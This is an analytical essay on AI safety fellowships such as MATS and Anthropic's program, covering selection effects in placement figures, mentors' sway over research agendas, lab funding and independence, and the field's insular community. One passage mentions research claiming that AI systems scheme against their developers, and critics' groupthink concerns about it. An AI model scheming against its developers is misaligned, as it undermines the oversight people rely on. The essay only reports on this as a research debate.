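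Alumni mentioned the résumé, the connections or the reference 75 times in total, and skill 32 times. The first three are all ways of becoming known or trusted. One person could evidently give several answers, so the counts don't show that twice as many people valued recognition, but they do suggest that alumni saw MATS as a source of credentials and contacts at least as much as a place to learn. That is to be expected if most of them arrived with a good part of their training.

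The survey was voluntary, and people with good jobs were probably more willing to respond. Its employment figures also look unreliable. For one group of 18 alumni, the table lists 94 percent at AI safety organisations and 100 percent at frontier labs, which is hard to reconcile with anything else MATS has reported about where its alumni work.

### How selection inflates a success rate

The larger difficulty is that programs report the results of participants they chose for being likely to do well. The part of a good result that comes from this choice, called the selection effect, can be much larger than the part that comes from the program.

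A hypothetical program has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are strong and 900 ordinary. Without any program, 60 percent of the strong applicants and 10 percent of the ordinary ones would have a safety job after 18 months. Taking part adds ten percentage points to anyone's chances. The program has 50 places and chooses fairly well, taking 40 strong applicants and 10 ordinary ones. The next 50 on its list are 30 strong and 20 ordinary applicants.

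| Invented group | Strong | Ordinary | In a safety job after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 fellows | 40 | 10 | 30 (60%) |
| The same 50, if the program had not existed | 40 | 10 | 25 (50%) |
| The next 50 applicants | 30 | 20 | 20 (40%) |
| All 950 rejected applicants | 60 | 890 | 125 (13%) |

The program could truthfully advertise that 60 percent of its fellows work in AI safety, compared with 13 percent of the people it rejected, but it caused only 10 points of that 47-point gap. Comparing the fellows with the next 50 applicants is much fairer, but still gives a gap of 20 points, twice the real effect.

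A lottery would remove the problem. The program could pick its best 100 applicants, 70 strong and 30 ordinary, and admit 50 of them at random. On average, those admitted and those turned away would each include 35 strong and 15 ordinary people. After 18 months, 55 percent of those admitted and 45 percent of those turned away would have safety jobs, which is the true difference of ten points.

None of the programs appears to have published such an experiment, or any comparison with rejected applicants. Anthropic gives a figure of over 35 percent hired, and MATS, when advertising its summer 2026 round, gave a figure of about 80 percent working directly in AI safety or security. Without that evidence, either figure could be an impressive result of training or of recruitment.

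An employer may not care whether a fellow learned anything in the program. If the fellowship reliably finds good researchers, its name on a CV is useful to a lab either way, just as education can be in Spence's model. The answer matters much more to a donor, who wants to know whether the field gained a researcher, and to a newcomer deciding whether to give up a job for the program.

The only evidence about what participants would have done without the program is their own guesses. Half of MATS's summer 2023 participants said they might have done independent research instead, 46 percent said they might have studied alone, and 41 percent said they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). One said they would have interned remotely with the same mentor. Many were clearly heading for the field already. But all 17 who answered an optional question thought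 they would have spent the time less usefully without MATS, eight of them much less usefully.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The two words cover a wide range of confidence, and people who enjoyed a program have reasons to credit it. Fourteen percent thought that MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10 percent thought it had done so by more than six.

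Kidd says MATS emphasizes speeding up promising researchers more than bringing new people into the field. If so, a count of who has a safety job after 18 months could miss much of the benefit. A fellow who finds a job after six months and a rejected applicant who finds one after seventeen would count the same. A fair test would record how long each person took to get the job and what they had produced by then.

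MATS could start without a lottery by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Mentors were interested enough to rank them, so they resemble the fellows far more closely than the other rejected applicants do. Some will have joined the Anthropic Fellows Program or another fellowship, so comparing them with MATS fellows would understate MATS's benefit. The groups are also small. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 55 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, so several programs would have to pool their records over several years.

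## What follows when AI companies decide who is an expert

If employers value a fellowship mainly because of whom it selects, then the people who choose the fellows shape the field. In the labs' own programs, these people are company staff, and in MATS many of them are. Some critics of this arrangement are academics who distrust AI safety as a movement. Others work in AI safety and worry that the field trains too many people for the same kind of work, or that its researchers can't risk offending the companies they are supposed to check.

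### Mentors' projects and the field's agenda

A newcomer usually earns recognition through a project that a mentor has proposed. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) maps these projects, using the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program. Garg, who had read many mentors' pages while applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, labelled each entry with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should learn.

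Such a count measures what mentors offer, which is the right measure for this objection. But it leaves out the labs' own fellowships, and the number of entries is not the number of places, because one stream can take several fellows.

Published AI safety work is concentrated in a few subjects. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 35 percent were about interpretability, 19 percent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 percent about alignment training. Nearly 94 percent relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the harm AI systems already do. About 1 percent of the safety papers studied people, and 0.4 percent audited a system.

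*Whose Safety?* concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites publicly to justify its work are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. This probably overstates the gap, because alignment researchers publish much of their theory and their arguments about catastrophe on forums and lab blogs, which the count did not include, and an interpretability paper can address such a risk without mentioning it. The figures also can't show that lab mentors caused the concentration on experiments with models, since machine-learning conferences would favor those experiments anyway.

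AI research as a whole offers a precedent. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the field up to 2021, argues that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outside actors set the agenda and judge results by narrow formal tests, but that this also led to a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger deep-learning models. Formal tests help newcomers without degrees, because a stranger can check a score without knowing who produced it. But people working on questions that have no agreed test have much less to show, however important the questions are.

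Interpretability has already had a boom of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in reverse-engineering models "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In 2024, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed the surge to students needing advisors, funders needing people to give grants to, and free pizza. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work, and people who had built their reputations on the subject had to consider that a major employer might lose interest.

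Mentors' choices do protect beginners from hopeless projects. A program can also correct for research fashions, as MATS may have done when it turned down most of the people who applied to mentor interpretability projects.

Newcomers who prefer governance also have options. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes how GovAI, a research organisation that studies how societies should govern AI, gave people from various professions and disciplines a supervised research project between January and April 2026. Anthropic has an economics and policy track, and Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists labour markets, AI governance and early warning signs of future risks among the track's possible subjects. This option is weaker, because a fellow who wanted to spend four months studying how Anthropic lobbies legislators would presumably need a different host.

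Even the governance programs mostly train researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, whose author entered the field through a selective pre-university fellowship, reports broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, although almost all entry programs prepare people for it. MATS's interviews with employers partly support this, since small organisations wanted more managers and communicators than they could find.

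### Execution or strategy

People close to MATS also argue about which skills deserve recognition. In a forum exchange in late 2025, a critic said that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about what the fellow knows of AI safety strategy, meaning which problems matter most and why. Ryan Kidd agreed that this was happening and thought it was a good thing.

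The critic, who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, attributed this to incentives. The employers with the most money are companies that want machine-learning researchers, and their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. A program that measures itself by placements will therefore be under great pressure to fill those jobs, even if the field is shorter of people who could lead an organisation. The critic also saw these companies as the main source of the danger, and was especially gloomy about recruiting people who do not seem to care much about that danger.

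Kidd replied that MATS fellows' technical ability had risen steadily by several measures, including mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. Most of the technical mentors the critic admired also seemed to look for research ability first, and to believe that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic agreed that people often can, but said mentors' ratings would go up anyway if MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted little besides machine-learning skill.

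The critic has the stronger argument here. A high rating from a mentor who wants fast experiments is poor evidence that a fellow can choose a good problem. The coding scores support Kidd's case even less, because MATS later found that they did not predict mentors' ratings.

A MATS mentor who joined the discussion cared more about whether newcomers want to understand how intelligence works than about whether they worry about human extinction. The mentor found most projects at the latest MATS poster session rather shallow, and pointed out that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, fellows' careers gain more from a project that strangers can easily recognise as an achievement. During a 2017 internship with Owain Evans, the mentor mostly just thought and produced only some blog posts, but believed that this led to deeper work later. For a recent MATS round, the mentor deliberately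 picked people who would be happy to do the same.

Such places seem rare. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills wrote in the same discussion that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses and that it was extremely hard to find one who would make room for just thinking about intelligence.

Mentors have a practical reason to reward execution, since after twelve weeks they can see whether the experiments worked. The TASTE project found that it is much harder to judge whether a fellow would choose good problems alone. But the fact that execution is easier to judge doesn't establish what the field needs. Kidd allowed that mentors might come to value strategy more as AI replaces or supplements the people who mainly run experiments.

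### Companies that train their own critics

Safety research often amounts to a judgement on a company, because it can show that the company's model is dangerous or that a safeguard does not work. That company may have trained the researcher and paid for the project, and the researcher may hope to work there.

Drawing on seven contributions to a special issue of *First Monday*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”* that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. This is their interpretation of other people's essays, and they do not measure how many papers went unwritten.

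A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this had probably changed.

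Fellows are somewhat freer than employees because they are expected to finish with work that others can read. The subliminal learning paper is evidence that they can publish unwelcome results. But the weakness it exposed affects the whole industry, so it is less awkward for Anthropic than a serious fault in its own newest model would be. A fellow who hopes for a job there may avoid looking for such a fault, even if nobody asks them to.

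Established researchers are not secure either. In late 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that each was given a different reason and that all the reasons were weak. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was, and The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that the dismissals began with a leak investigation. If the researchers did leak confidential material, many companies would have dismissed them. Whatever the reason for a dismissal, it can leave a newcomer without a sponsor overnight, much as OpenAI's Superalignment students lost theirs.

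People who want to reduce the risks from AI have long disagreed about whether to work at AI companies. 80,000 Hours collected eleven anonymous answers on whether such people should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. A lab fellowship raises a milder form of this question, because the fellow does safety research but also strengthens the company's claim to take safety seriously.

Wiblin argues that one reason to join an AI company is that objections from inside can have a lot of influence, because companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to use this influence after the company circulated a draft law that would have made it very hard for the American government to halt dangerous AI development. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, but it is unclear how much the staff had to do with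 that, because the draft had also drawn fierce public criticism. Wiblin also wants more journalists and outside experts to scrutinize the labs, but outside experts need technical knowledge, which many people learn from the labs.

Defenders of the labs' role can point to the labs' greater resources, which is a strong practical argument. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 GPUs in 2025. According to Transformer, a doctoral student in computer science typically earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Most fellows work without internal models, so mentors and the chance of a job probably matter more to them than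 model access.

Many people trained by lab researchers go on to work outside the labs, including at the AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood Research. Their staff can criticise a lab without risking their salaries in the same way as lab employees. But much of the nonprofit side of the field depends on a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from labs. A newcomer who avoids the companies may rely on the same funder as many colleagues, and will still work with former lab staff.

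*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* defends the funders' approach, and its writer considers programs such as MATS and Constellation extremely effective. The writer knows these programs well but works on the Coefficient Giving team that has funded them, and so is judging the team's own grants. There is still little independent evidence. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which draws on a dataset of about 600 fellows, lists as open questions which labs hire from which fellowships and how many alumni still work in AI safety after one, two or three years.

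### A community that recognises its own members

The fullest sociological account of the field is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in the same issue of First Monday. It examines how people in AI safety build and maintain their community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. Ahmed and colleagues call this community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions.

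Ahmed and colleagues' main claim is that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. The groups shared an interest in effective altruism, threats to human survival, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Recruiting people and producing knowledge then support each other. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the community's forums, and chooses a career in reducing risks from AI. The student joins a technology company to build language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that one community has influenced all these decisions, and is also influencing how governments and the media think about AI.

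According to the study, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for many organisations and projects that strengthened the community in 2022. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept going.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and takes from it that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, both of which matter for newcomers. An ethnography can show well how recognition works, but it can't establish how many people follow the imagined student's path or whether the community's beliefs about AI are wrong. All specialists learn from other specialists, and Collins and Evans would expect people with real expertise in a new subject to form a small group.

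Shazeda Ahmed, the study's first author, has since criticized the community more sharply. According to the podcast page *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks it keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fears that China will build very capable AI first. People in the field do use urgency to justify working with those they already know. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But AI has advanced quickly, so a person could feel that urgency without getting it from a forum.

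In a newer study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified papers and authors by how many keywords came from each field's list, and mapped co-authorship among people with more than one paper.

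They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The share was 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher. (The overall share is higher than both because it counts each cross-field collaboration once, while that same collaboration lowers the share for each field.) Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 percent.

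The divide is real but less sharp than it appears from these numbers. By Roytburg and Miller's own scoring, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors on the map had used terms from both fields. The study also left out preprints, so it missed much of what labs and fellows publish. Scientists normally work mostly with colleagues from their own field, but this becomes a problem for a newcomer when the few people who can vouch for them all hold similar views.

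Trusting familiar people saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone Altair already knew. The Alignment Forum requires its members to have earned significant trust from existing members, and doing alignment work for a living is not enough. Relying on familiar people also risks groupthink, according to critics of recent research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. They noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers claiming to find such behavior, and compared the risk with mistakes scientists made 50 years ago when they tried to teach apes language.

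Experienced people from other fields also struggle to gain that trust. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law, communications and similar work, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Probably few of them were looking for alignment research jobs, but they had references and long careers, which recent graduates lack.

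Lab fellowships partly answer this objection. Strangers can apply through a published form and take a test instead of relying on a private message to a friend, though the need for referees brings personal contacts back in. As a further remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers be required to share their research materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. A fellow with open code and data would then depend a little less on what the mentor says.

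### Recognition outside the community

Universities have become more welcoming to alignment research. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as very fringe, and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Harvard Career Services' listing *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow* advertised a fellowship in London with mentors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. But careers offices advertise all kinds of openings, and advertising a fellowship is far from a department accepting one in place of a doctorate when it appoints a professor.

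Fellows can gain recognition outside the alignment field more easily through conference papers. *Whose Safety?* found that 97.1 percent of its safety papers had appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, where fellows compete with everyone else and reviewers need not know their mentors. Some researchers in language processing still complain that newcomers to interpretability do not engage seriously with mainstream venues and keep reinventing existing methods. Three conferences on AI ethics and trustworthy machine learning published only 63 of the safety papers in six years. A fellow's publications may therefore impress a machine-learning department but mean little to scholars who study the effects of AI on society.

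The field has widened somewhat. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that scholars had criticized AI safety for ideological sameness and for excluding outsiders, and that safety research has since expanded to include technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems. OpenAI invited social scientists to apply for its Safety Fellowship, though Help Net Security reports that the company preferred empirically grounded and technically strong work. A careful study of how people use a model could meet that standard if a mentor were willing to supervise it.

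Standing gained in the field seems to be accepted most widely outside it in government hiring. Joseph Bloom, for example, moved from MATS to the AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American equivalent. Both bodies were new and needed people who understood advanced AI when few people did. Ahmed and colleagues would see such appointments differently, since they regard the spread of community members into policy organisations as the way the community keeps its influence. An appointment by a regulator with no ties to AI safety would be better evidence that outsiders accept these credentials.
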